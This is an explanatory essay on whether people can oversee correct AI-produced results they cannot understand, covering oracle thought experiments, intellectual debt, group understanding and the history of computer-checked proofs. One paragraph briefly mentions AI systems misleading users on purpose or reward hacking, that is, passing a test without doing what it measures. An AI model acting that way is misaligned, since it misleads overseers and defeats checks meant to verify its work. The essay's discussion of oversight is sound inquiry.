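# Correct Answers Without Human Understanding: Can People Oversee Knowledge They Cannot Follow?

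## The problem of correct answers that no one understands

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce results that pass every check experts apply but that no person can explain. Some are mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read. Others are predictions, such as the shape a protein will fold into, that turn out to be correct, though no one can say why. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about how much this matters. They dispute whether a science has advanced when it gains an answer without an explanation, and whether people can steer and correct a society that depends on such answers.

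### An oracle that gives no reasons

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), by the computer scientist Heidari and the philosopher Mohseni, begins with a thought experiment about an oracle that answers any question correctly. It can produce a working vaccine against a new virus, or settle an old conjecture with a proof that a computer can check. But it never gives its reasons, and people may be unable to work them out for themselves. Heidari and Mohseni think most people would use the answers and would be right to do so.

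The oracle's users could cure diseases and settle theorems, and they would still choose the questions and decide what the answers mean for their own lives. But none of them could explain why the vaccine works or carry on the research if the oracle disappeared.

Thirty years earlier, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) described a weaker oracle in *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality*. He imagines that a visitor from another planet leaves behind a machine that predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. If engineers describe a spaceship design and a test flight, the machine might predict an explosion on takeoff, but it can't produce a design or a way to prevent the explosion. The engineers have to understand how the ship works to fix it. Deutsch concludes that the machine would replace laboratories and test pilots but leave theorists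 with as much to do as before. He adds that, in a sense, people already have such an oracle in the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment they perform.

Much of this argument fails against Heidari and Mohseni's stronger oracle, because engineers who ask it for a ship that does not explode will get one. A narrower argument still holds, because the oracle answers only the question it receives. A crew that asks only about takeoff learns nothing about landing, and they need some understanding of what a flight involves to think of asking about landing. They could ask for a list of everything dangerous about the ship, and the list would be correct, but it would depend on what they had told the oracle to count as a danger.

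Reasons also provide information that a bare prediction leaves out. Deutsch would take more precautions against a forecast wind if the forecasters expected it because of a distant hurricane than if they expected it because of a nearby area of high pressure, although the forecast for tomorrow might be the same. People can also apply reasons to new problems. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which a computer finds the best material yet for storing energy. The discovery might transform the battery industry, but chemists would have gained no understanding if they could not use the principles behind it elsewhere without running the computer again.

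### Verified results, understood results and oversight

A *verified result* is a claim that has passed a check its field accepts. The check may be a replication in a laboratory science, a clinical trial in medicine, or a computer program that goes through the proof in mathematics. Passing the check does not guarantee that the claim is true. Heidari and Mohseni, who distinguish verified findings from understood ones, point out that a replication shows only that a result is robust. A formal check shows that a statement, as written, follows, provided the checker is sound.

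An *understood result* is a verified result that some people can explain, defend, criticize and extend without the machine that produced it. Not everyone who relies on the result has to understand it. A patient can take a drug without knowing pharmacology, as long as there are pharmacologists who can explain and defend its use. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but most cases can be decided by checking whether people can explain the result and put it to new uses.

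People sometimes explain a correct answer only long after finding it. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain writes in *Intellectual Debt* that aspirin was discovered in 1897 but that no one explained how it works until 1995. For most of that time, doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain but did not know how. Zittrain also cites modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, whose package insert lists its mechanism as unknown.

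In mathematics, people can know that a proof is correct without understanding it, because software called a *proof assistant* can check every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The one that comes up most often is Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes as a programming language in which people can state mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to verify them. Mathematicians writing for each other skip steps that a trained reader can supply. Lean accepts no skipped steps, so formal proofs are long, but a person can use Lean to check one without knowing what it is about. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certifies a proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code,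 and no person has read all of it.

*Oversight* is the ability to set a system's aims, notice when it departs from them, and correct or stop it. The system might be one AI model, a hospital that relies on several, or a whole economy. Overseers can lose part of this ability and keep the rest. For example, if they have a working off switch but no way to notice trouble, they will not know when to press it.

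### Error, deception and secrecy

Most criticism of AI concerns wrong answers, biased answers and malicious use. Zittrain accepts these criticisms but also worries about what happens when AI gets things right and people come to depend on it. This worry is easy to confuse with related ones.

Checking is meant to catch wrong answers. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, a sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code. More checking might have caught the error sooner, but it would not help a reader who already accepts that a theorem is true and wants to know why.

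Deception is a separate problem. A system might mislead its users on purpose, or it might pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Xena reports that some people distrust Lean code from AI systems for this reason. An honest system would remove their suspicion but could still leave them without understanding. Even if the oracle printed its reasons truthfully and in full, they might run to millions of lines that nobody could follow. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate and less biased than human researchers. They assume nothing about whether it acts on human values, and their argument does not depend on it misbehaving.

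Some correct answers are withheld. In a joint statement with OpenAI dated 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, but for security reasons they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Outside cryptographers do not know the details, but could start working on them if they were published. The Riemann proof has been published, and dozens of people have compiled its code, but they still cannot follow it.

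In practice these problems occur together. Zittrain notes that when a company keeps its models private, the academics who would most like to find the missing explanations cannot study them. The thought experiment also stipulates that the oracle is always right, whereas people living with real systems have to judge from a track record. Heidari and Mohseni warn that past accuracy does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain or show that a system pursues human ends, and that confirming either requires a check that does not depend entirely on the system itself. A lack of understanding may therefore make error and deception harder to catch. The oracle thought experiment excludes both to test whether any problem remains without them.

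### From one unexplained answer to thousands

One unexplained answer does little harm. Zittrain remarks that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. Anesthetists put patients to sleep for more than a century without fully understanding how the drugs worked, and Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors still use lithium, a psychiatric drug, without that understanding. People understand the rest of medicine fairly well. Doctors know what a healthy patient looks like, what a dose is and how to read a trial, and they would probably notice if one of these drugs stopped working.

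When people use an answer that works and put off learning why it works, they take on what Zittrain calls *intellectual debt*. One reason he gives for worrying as this debt accumulates is that unexplained answers can interact. Suppose that ten drugs are each safe alone and that nobody knows how any of them works. They can be combined in 1,013 ways, and twenty such drugs can be combined in more than a million. No one will run a million trials, and in practice, Zittrain writes, people discover the bad interactions after the drugs reach the market. A theory of how the drugs work greatly shortens the search. A pharmacologist who knows that the same enzyme breaks down two drugs can suspect a bad interaction before any patient takes both.

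Things can go wrong even when every answer is right, because an answer is right only about the question someone asked, under the conditions that held when they asked it. Conditions change, and answers combine in ways that nobody asked about. A case from 2011 shows how answers can combine badly. The biologist Michael Eisen learned from a student that the cheapest copy of an unremarkable genetics book on Amazon cost just over $1.7 million. Eisen watched the prices climb and worked out the cause. One seller set its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The rival, which probably had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule makes sense for the seller who uses it, but together they multiply the price by about 1.27 in each round, so a $100 book would pass a million dollars after 39 rounds.

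Eisen caught this because he knew roughly what a book costs, and he could explain it because the rules were two percentages that he could work out with arithmetic. Neither advantage is certain to last. Few people know roughly what a model that schedules a power grid should output, and a large model is too complex to be described by two percentages.

Faults also appear far from their causes. When the Royal Bank of Scotland installed a routine software patch in 2012, millions of customers lost access to their money. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not make bail, and a couple faced eviction from their newly bought house because the bank had not recorded their payment. Repairs took days as staff tried to find out what had happened, even though people had written the software.

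Suppose a country's drug doses, water treatment and sentencing rules all come from an oracle, and illness slowly rises in one region. The drug may act differently in a population that has aged since the trial. It may react with something in the water. Or the courts may be sending more sick people to prisons there. Each component would still pass the check it passed when it was adopted. Investigators could consult the oracle, but only if they had noticed the rise, thought it abnormal, and had some idea what to ask.

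Zittrain argues that a theory gives advance warning, because people can see when it stops working well. People who have correct answers but no theory would lack that warning. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-generated theories that predict accurately but do not rest on reasoning people can follow. Scientists could not argue about such theories or know when they break. Heidari and Mohseni make the strongest claim, that a society that can act on the world without understanding it cannot recognize its own mistakes and gradually cedes control to the systems it relies on.

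That last claim is a projection from modest cases. The bank's patch and the two booksellers involved ordinary software, and people resolved both problems. These cases show that parts that work individually can fail together, and that repairs can take a long time when nobody sees the whole system. They do not show that thousands of unexplained results would defeat human overseers, who would presumably have AI systems to help them. It is easier to show that the share of verified results that anyone understands must fall if AI systems verify results faster than people can absorb them. A single release of 722 papers is already more than mathematicians can absorb quickly.

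### Two replies

The question, then, is whether people can oversee a society that runs on verified results they do not understand.

Researchers disagree about whether checking an answer is enough or someone must also understand it. Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that dependence on opaque AI raises no new problem for the philosophy of shared knowledge, using the example of AlphaFold2, a system that predicts protein structures. Heidari and Mohseni read Ortmann as requiring only that a system's reliability be well established. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people must be able to share and follow a proof, and that it must give them insight, which they think the AI proofs have not done.

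Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, find the same split among mathematicians, whom they divide into "traditionalists" and "accelerationists." Traditionalists hold that a statement isn't proved if no human can understand the argument. Accelerationists reply that useful methods have often come before understanding, as calculus came more than a century before its rigorous foundations. Yu and Jia fear that mathematicians will come to approve lists of proofs they can no longer follow.

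Ortmann's reply is about when scientists may rely on an instrument, while De Toffoli and Duede's is about what should count as proof. A person could agree with all three and still not know who would notice if the country with the oracle began to go wrong. "Someone must understand" is also vague. It could mean every citizen, a handful of specialists, or a profession whose members each understand part of it, and these would take very different amounts of effort to maintain.

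## What understanding is, and who has to have it

### Being told why

Suppose a house burns down because of faulty wiring. A fire investigator tells the owner, who tells her young daughter. The daughter now knows why the house burned down, because she has the right explanation and got it from someone reliable. But she doesn't know how wiring can start a fire, so she couldn't say whether switching off the power would have prevented the fire, or whether the neighbors should check their own wiring. Many philosophers conclude from cases like this that a person can know why something happened without understanding why.

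The daughter's belief rests on *testimony*, which is what philosophers call it when people believe something because someone told them. Testimony can pass on knowledge in a sentence, but on many accounts it can't pass on understanding the same way, because the listener has to grasp for herself how the cause leads to the effect. Her mother can help by explaining what a short circuit is and showing her a melted cable, but the daughter will understand the fire only when she can reason about it on her own.

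Other philosophers see only a difference of degree. They hold that understanding why something happened is just knowing a correct explanation of it, and that the daughter knows a very small part of the explanation. Both camps agree that a student who has memorized a full explanation but can't reason with it does not understand. So even when an AI system gives a correct explanation with its answer, its users may still be far from understanding it.

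### Understanding as ability

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that people who understand why something is so have a command of the connection between the fact and its reason. They can explain it in their own words and work out what would follow if the reason were different. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, ties understanding to scientists' skill in using their theories. He calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. A physicist who pictures a gas as moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Another physicist might get the same answer from a program without picturing the gas this way.

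In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) develops an account of this kind for mathematics. A teacher who is asked what it means for a student to understand groups, a basic structure in algebra, will probably list things the student can do, such as giving examples of groups and applying the standard theorems about them. Avigad thinks a theory of mathematical understanding only has to describe such abilities. Checking a proof line by line is just one of them. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that almost everyone also wants to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. A reader who still sees the order as arbitrary could not have found the proof and will struggle to adapt it.

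Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has the abilities. They might belong to a student, a community of mathematicians or a neural network. Anyone who thinks people must have them, even if a machine already does, needs a separate argument.

### Four tests on a small theorem

People can test whether someone understands a result by checking for the abilities that understanding should bring: explaining the key idea, answering what-if questions, spotting an error that an examiner has planted in the argument, and solving a new case. A formula from school mathematics shows how these tests work. The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, so the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050.

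One proof uses induction. The formula is right for n = 1, because 1 × 2/2 = 1. If it is right for some number n, then adding the next number, n + 1, gives n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1), which equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. This is the same formula with n + 1 in place of n. So whenever the formula is right for one number, it is right for the next. Since it is right for 1, it is right for 2, for 3 and for every number after that.

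Another proof starts by writing the sum forward, 1 + 2 + … + n, and then backward underneath, n + (n − 1) + … + 1. Each column adds up to n + 1. There are n columns, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row is half of that.

A student who has checked only the induction proof can be certain of the formula and still do badly on the tests. The proof starts from the formula, so she can't say where the formula came from. If the examiner asks for the sum of the first n odd numbers, she needs to guess a new formula before she can use induction.

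A student who understands the other proof can say in one sentence that the numbers form pairs with equal totals. She sees that the odd numbers from 1 to 2n − 1 do too, with 2n in each column, so they add up to n². If the examiner asks about the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, she can predict that the method will fail, because 1 + 16 and 4 + 9 are different. If he falsely claims that the original sum is n²/2, she objects that he has the wrong total for each column. She can also count the logs in a pile that has 5 in the top row, 20 in the bottom row and one more in each row than in the row above. The 16 rows form 8 pairs of 25 logs, so the pile has 200 logs.

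The induction proof gives some understanding too. It shows that the formula grows by the right amount at each step, and a student who has learned the method can use it on hundreds of other formulas.

How much a proof explains also depends on what the reader already knows. Avigad compares two proofs that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, then so is their product. For example, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². One proof multiplies everything out and rearranges the terms, for no obvious reason, until two squares appear. The other uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a "norm," a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since the sums of two squares are exactly the norms, the theorem follows in one line. Avigad writes that this proof gives even experts a warm feeling, but it would explain little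 to a reader who had never met the square root of −1.

Written answers to such tests are poor evidence when a candidate can get them from an AI system. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) points out that teachers could replace routine exercises with tasks such as diagnosing a flawed argument, but that AI systems are getting better at those too. Oral examinations work better because the examiner can follow up on an answer, but they take a lot of time. Heidari and Mohseni would test researchers in the talks, examinations and exchanges with reviewers that researchers already face. They care less about whether a researcher used AI than about whether the researcher can defend the work without it.

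Moradifam also worries that understanding itself may change when a machine produces the proof first, because mathematicians can then only interpret a proof they would otherwise have come to understand by building it. On an ability account, this difference matters only if it affects what they can do, so someone who learned the proof from a machine and passes all four tests has understood it.

### What the work is for

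In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) made the best-known argument that mathematics exists to produce understanding. He held that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this work. He observed that people who are new to computers may print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realize they didn't want the list. He thought that mathematicians who objected to the computer proof of the four color theorem mostly believed the theorem and wanted to understand it.

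Thurston drew some of his evidence from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it, because he was "cleaning it out." Thurston blamed his papers, which were hard to learn from, rather than a lack of interesting problems. He also blamed his assumption that colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems. By the time he wrote the essay, few mathematicians understood foliations as well as people had in those years. He tried harder to explain his next subject, and mailed informal notes to about 1,200 people. He found that he could explain some parts of a proof to one group of specialists in two minutes, while another group needed an hour.

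An article by the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had prompted Thurston's essay. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), they objected that Thurston had described the kind of understanding a teacher might want for students, and had steered the discussion away from whether readers can rely on published proofs.

Idrissi (2026) takes a position between them in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He is a mathematician who uses AI models a lot, and he most values explaining why things are true. But he thinks knowing that a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof teaches him nothing. If an AI worked through a huge number of cases to settle a question that had bothered him for years, he would want to know the answer but would still consider the work unfinished.

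Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about progress. Alexander Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge, so each correct new theorem in OpenAI's 722 papers would count as progress as soon as someone has established it. Finnur Dellsén holds that science progresses when scientists come to grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. Heidari and Mohseni, who side with Dellsén, call such theorems potential progress until people can explain, criticize and build on them. Bird also allows that a community can know something that none of its members knows, and *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) draws on his account to argue that even the untested predictions of an opaque protein model can be scientific knowledge.

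### Understanding in a group

No one understands the whole of medicine or physics, so a group must be able to understand more than any of its members. Heidari and Mohseni list three abilities that a scientific community needs. *Comprehension* is the ability to explain a claim, including its assumptions and limitations. *Critical assessment* is the ability to challenge the claim and, if necessary, reject it. *Capability retention* is the ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to damage critical assessment and capability retention more readily than comprehension.

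*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they were looking for. Many of the authors could not have said where a given number came from. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it. Yet each part of the work presumably had someone who could explain it.

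The philosopher Kenneth Boyd has warned against taking the idea of group understanding too far. If a group can understand something that no member grasps even in part, the idea is empty, and a locked library might count as understanding what its books contain. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that human members understand the parts and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

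Even that may not be enough if nobody sees how the parts connect. If 1,700 mathematicians divided up the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof and each mastered 10,000, together they could find an error planted anywhere in it, but none could explain its key idea. The physicists did better. The few who knew the data best drafted the paper, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and how to help other physicists understand it. A group that understands a result needs some members who know how the parts fit together, even if they take the details on trust.

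It also needs new members. Heidari and Mohseni call understanding durable only if each generation of researchers acquires it afresh, since an archive of results does not ensure this by itself. Thurston made the same point in a 2010 online post, reproduced in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), where he wrote that mathematics exists only in "a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding." His papers on foliations remained in libraries, but most of the people who could use them left the field.

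### The objection that everyone already depends on experts

Most people rely on other people's understanding for nearly everything they believe. Philosophers call this *epistemic dependence*, which means relying on someone or something else for a belief whose grounds one can't assess. Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and he could not follow some of it. He struggled with first-year calculus, so he may never be able to judge the evidence for relativity.

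Hardwig concludes that it is rational to believe something because one has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists defer in the same way when they cite results they have not checked. If this is rational, it is hard to see what could be wrong with deferring to a machine with a better record than the experts.

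Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people depend on a human expert, someone in the community still has the understanding. Others can question the expert, hold her to account and contest what she says. If she retires or proves incompetent, a colleague can replace her.

Questioning protects people less than this reply suggests. Hardwig admits that by questioning his doctor he might catch an obvious quack but probably not a subtler one. If he raised a clever objection, only someone with the doctor's training could judge whether it was any good. Patients are protected because other doctors can question the one treating them. Bias and bad faith also matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself instead of taking it on trust. So a society needs enough people who understand a subject to check one another and train their successors.

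*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) is mainly about accountability. Scientists trust their colleagues, so a colleague who fakes data betrays them, while an instrument that breaks only disappoints them. They can responsibly use instruments they don't understand as long as someone else understands those instruments and answers for them. Koskinen argues that many AI systems have no such person. These systems have *epistemic opacity*, which means that a person cannot know all the relevant steps that lead to their output. Users can sometimes remove opacity by learning more. In many AI systems, however, the opacity is *essential*, meaning that learning more cannot remove it, because the process is too fast and complex for any human to follow, including the developers.

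Opacity can't be the whole problem, because human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves, as a philosophy post on Crooked Timber (2026) points out. A doctor may be unable to list the steps by which she recognized a disease, but she can give reasons that colleagues can check, and she can lose her license if she is careless. Ortmann, replying to Koskinen in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists need good evidence that a system is reliable in the setting where they use it, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers, but that nobody has to understand its inner workings. On this view, the people who test the system are the ones who have to be accountable.

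### A result that no expert holds

Hardwig sets a condition that limits Ortmann's answer. If one person believes something on the authority of another, who believes it on the authority of a third, the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Suppose dozens of people have compiled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean without finding an error. A professor believes the theorem because of their checks, and a student believes it because the professor told her. The people who ran the checks have evidence that the theorem is true, and others understand how Lean checks a step and can vouch for it. The student has good grounds for her belief, as Ortmann would say. But if she asks why the theorem is true, her professor can't tell her, and neither can the people who ran the checks or built Lean. Heidari and Mohseni compare this position to having the word of a reliable source. The appeal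 to experts therefore justifies believing results that no one understands, but it can't supply an understanding that no expert has.

### An AI that can be questioned

The oracle in the thought experiment gives no reasons, but people question real AI systems all the time. Suppose one of these systems could explain the key idea of a proof it produced, handle what-if questions, find planted errors and solve new cases. On an ability account of understanding, it would understand the proof. People could then rely on it much as patients rely on a doctor, and ask it for its reasons.

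Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out that a scientific community might one day admit AI systems as members and hold them responsible. At present the systems stake no reputation on their claims and face no professional sanctions, although their developers can be held to account. Even responsible AI members would not be enough for Heidari and Mohseni, because a society in which only the machines understood would no longer govern itself. They concede that the practical need for human understanding would shrink if people could confirm, independently of AI, that the systems were reliable and pursued human aims. The remaining case for human understanding would rest on its value for its own sake and on the value of self-government, and someone who cared only about correct answers could reject both.

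People can also question an AI to understand the result themselves. Moradifam describes AI as an unusually patient tutor that will always offer another example or an easier starting point. If its users can later pass the tests without it, they understand the result themselves. But the AI sounds just as confident when it is wrong, and a beginner is no more able to notice the mistake than Hardwig was with his doctor.

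Idrissi has the training to notice mistakes, and he still takes precautions. He usually gives a promising argument from one model to two or three others, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because different models' errors are correlated. In his experience, a model's argument can contain one mistake among a lot of sensible mathematics, and finding it takes expertise. He would keep auditing even a system with an excellent record, since an update might change how it performs. Patients can ask for a second opinion from a doctor who trained elsewhere, but an independent second opinion on AI-generated mathematics still has to come from a person who understands the field.

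### The objection that understanding has always been lost

Perhaps communities can manage with less understanding than this. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does, yet science still works. Heidari and Mohseni raise this objection to their own view and reply that no community ever understands everything, so a practice should be judged by whether it moves the community closer to full understanding or further from it.

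They also see two differences between the earlier losses and the present risk. When scientists stopped doing a task, specialists, toolmakers or teachers usually still understood it, whereas AI can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. Earlier tools also did particular steps and left people to judge the results, but AI can do a whole research project, including the criticism that would have exposed its mistakes.

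When mathematicians left foliation theory, much of what they had understood did not pass to anyone, even though no machine had replaced them. A student who wanted to recover it could still read papers by someone who had understood the subject, and for many years could write to him with questions. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis and no person had understood why it was true, a student could question the machine but could not yet find a person to ask.

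## The four color theorem, the Kepler conjecture and proofs no one can survey

Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about proofs that no one can read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem, that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same color. They used a computer to do calculations too long for any person. In 1998 Thomas Hales also used a computer to prove the Kepler conjecture, which is about how tightly spheres can pack together. Many of the positions that people now take on AI proofs first appeared in the arguments over these two proofs.

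### How the four color proof works

The strategy comes from Alfred Kempe, who published a supposed proof in 1879. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it 11 years later, as Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) recounts. Kempe assumed that some maps need five colors and picked one with as few regions as possible, so that four colors would be enough for any smaller map. If he could show that this map cannot exist, the theorem would follow.

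Every map has a region with at most five sides. Gonthier's short derivation in *Formal Proof* needs to cover only maps where three borders meet at every corner. Suppose such a map has N corners, E borders and F regions, counting the area outside as a region. Each border has two ends, so 3N = 2E. Euler's formula for flat maps gives N − E + F = 2. Together these equations imply that the average number of sides per region is 6 − 12/F, which is below six, so at least one region has five sides or fewer. Regions with two, three, four and five sides therefore form an *unavoidable set*, meaning a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them.

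Kempe then tried to show that each arrangement on the list is *reducible*, meaning that it can't occur in the smallest map that needs five colors. This is easy for a region with three sides. Erasing one side merges the region with a neighbor, and four colors are enough for the smaller map that results. When the side is put back, the three neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for the region itself.

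The neighbors of a four-sided region may use all four colors, say red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. The red neighbor belongs to a chain of connected red and green regions. If this chain doesn't reach the green neighbor, swapping red and green along it frees red for the middle region. If it does, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbor's side frees blue. For a five-sided region, Kempe needed two swaps, and Heawood showed that one can prevent the other from working.

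Mathematicians handled the five-sided region by replacing it with larger clusters of regions that are reducible. To find enough clusters, they used *discharging*, a method that Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. The method assigns each region a number equal to its number of sides, then moves fractions of these numbers between neighboring regions under fixed rules. The total stays the same, so the average is still below six, and some region must end up below six. The last step is to list every neighborhood where this could happen and show that each contains a reducible cluster.

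Appel and Haken cut their unavoidable set to 1,936 clusters and then to 1,482. The philosophers Duede and Davey (2025), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give the number as 1,834 and say that the computer ran for more than a month. The computer had to show that each cluster is reducible. In the simplest version of this check, a program goes through every way of coloring the ring of regions around a cluster. Each coloring must either extend to the cluster or turn into one that does after some of Kempe's swaps. Checking that four colors are enough for each cluster, which is how some philosophical accounts describe the task, would be far easier and would show nothing about the rest of the map.

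The proof has too many cases for anyone to check by hand. Gonthier reports that a later version has 137 clusters with 14 regions in their rings, and that each cluster has about 20 million cases. A person who checked one case per second without sleeping would need about 87 years to finish those clusters.

### How mathematicians came to trust the computation

Some people distrusted the computed part of the proof, and others distrusted the long written part. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, retell Appel's story about a talk in Berkeley in 1977. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. In the 1980s a student named Ulrich Schmidt checked details of the proof and found an error, but Appel and Haken replied that it did not affect the result. Haken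 told a congress in Helsinki that a printout of the full proof might fill 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" (quoted in Gamburd, 2026, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*).

In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that needed only 633 clusters. Mathematicians accepted it at once, but Gonthier still saw a weakness in both proofs, because a reader could check the text but not the code. Running the code again would only repeat any mistake the programmer had made.

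*Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) had already proposed using the computer more as a remedy. People would first prove that the theorem is true if the program returns yes, and then have a computer check that proof too. Gonthier did this with a proof assistant called Coq. He started in 2000 with part of the 1997 code, but he could only confirm that he had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do by formalizing the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005. He proved that every cluster his program reports as reducible is reducible, and then ran the program on all the clusters inside Coq.

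Gonthier also found some new mathematics while formalizing the proof, including a definition of a flat map that doesn't use geometry. He had to spell out every step in Coq and look for simplifications to cope with the detail. He saw formalizing a proof as a way to understand it better.

### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that Appel and Haken had changed the nature of mathematics. His argument is about *surveyable proofs*, which are proofs that a human mathematician can go through and check as a whole. It also uses the philosophical distinction between *a priori* knowledge, which people can have by reasoning alone, and empirical knowledge, which depends on observation or experiment. In outline, following Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, it goes like this:

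1. Proofs are convincing, surveyable and possible to write out in a formal language.
2. The four color proof is not surveyable, because no one could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians believe the result of those calculations because they trust the computer, and this trust rests on empirical facts about machines and programs.
4. So either the theorem has no proof, or mathematics has become partly empirical and the meaning of "proof" has to change.

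Tymoczko thought that mathematicians did know the four color theorem, but that it was the first theorem they knew partly by experiment.

Secco and Pereira complain that he uses "survey" sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking each step. Following the philosopher Bassler, they call a proof *locally* surveyable if a person can check every step, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four color proof is not locally surveyable, but anyone who has followed the outline above has begun to survey it globally.

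Paul Teller rejected Tymoczko's first premise. He thought surveying is how people check a proof and has nothing to do with whether it is one. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense. A computer's proof that no one can follow is also a proof, provided the computer used ordinary methods. People may worry that it contains a mistake, but the same worry applies to any long proof.

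Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that mathematicians relied on empirical facts about the computer, but they denied that this was new. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper trusts that they copied the figures correctly and didn't lose concentration, which is also an empirical matter. This undermines the contrast with older proofs that Tymoczko's conclusion depends on.

In 1983 mathematicians announced that they had finished classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Fukui (2026) points out in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that about a hundred authors wrote the proof in hundreds of articles, and that no referee ever read all of it. One case turned out to be missing, and filling the gap in 2004 took more than 1,200 pages. Anyone who believes the theorem is relying on the care of about a hundred people. If relying on a computer makes a theorem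 empirical, it is hard to see why relying on these people does not.

Tyler Burge attacked the third premise, that belief in the theorem rests on facts about computers. Duede and Davey explain his reply with an example about memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and uses it. She doesn't first test whether her memory is reliable, and she won't mention her memory in the paper. She relies on the reasoning she remembers. Burge thinks Appel and Haken could rely on their computer in the same way, since it carried out their own reasoning and they knew what it was doing at each stage. Evidence of a malfunction would have given them a reason to doubt the result, but they didn't need evidence that the machine was working in order to believe the result.

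Burge's reply fits Appel and Haken better than it fits everyone else, because most mathematicians had never seen the program and were taking other people's word for it. Even the people who write a program can be wrong about what it does, which is why Gonthier wanted a proof that the code was correct.

Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that our knowledge of the four color theorem is partly empirical, but he didn't think this made it unreliable. He wrote that a computer's report that it has found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. So people who disagree about whether the theorem is known a priori may still agree about how much to trust the computer.

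### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer files. Like Appel and Haken, he had reduced an infinite problem to a long list of cases. He worked through them by computer using *linear programming*, a standard method for finding the largest value a quantity can reach within given limits.

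The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave the proof to a panel of 12 referees. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, they reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with their caveat.

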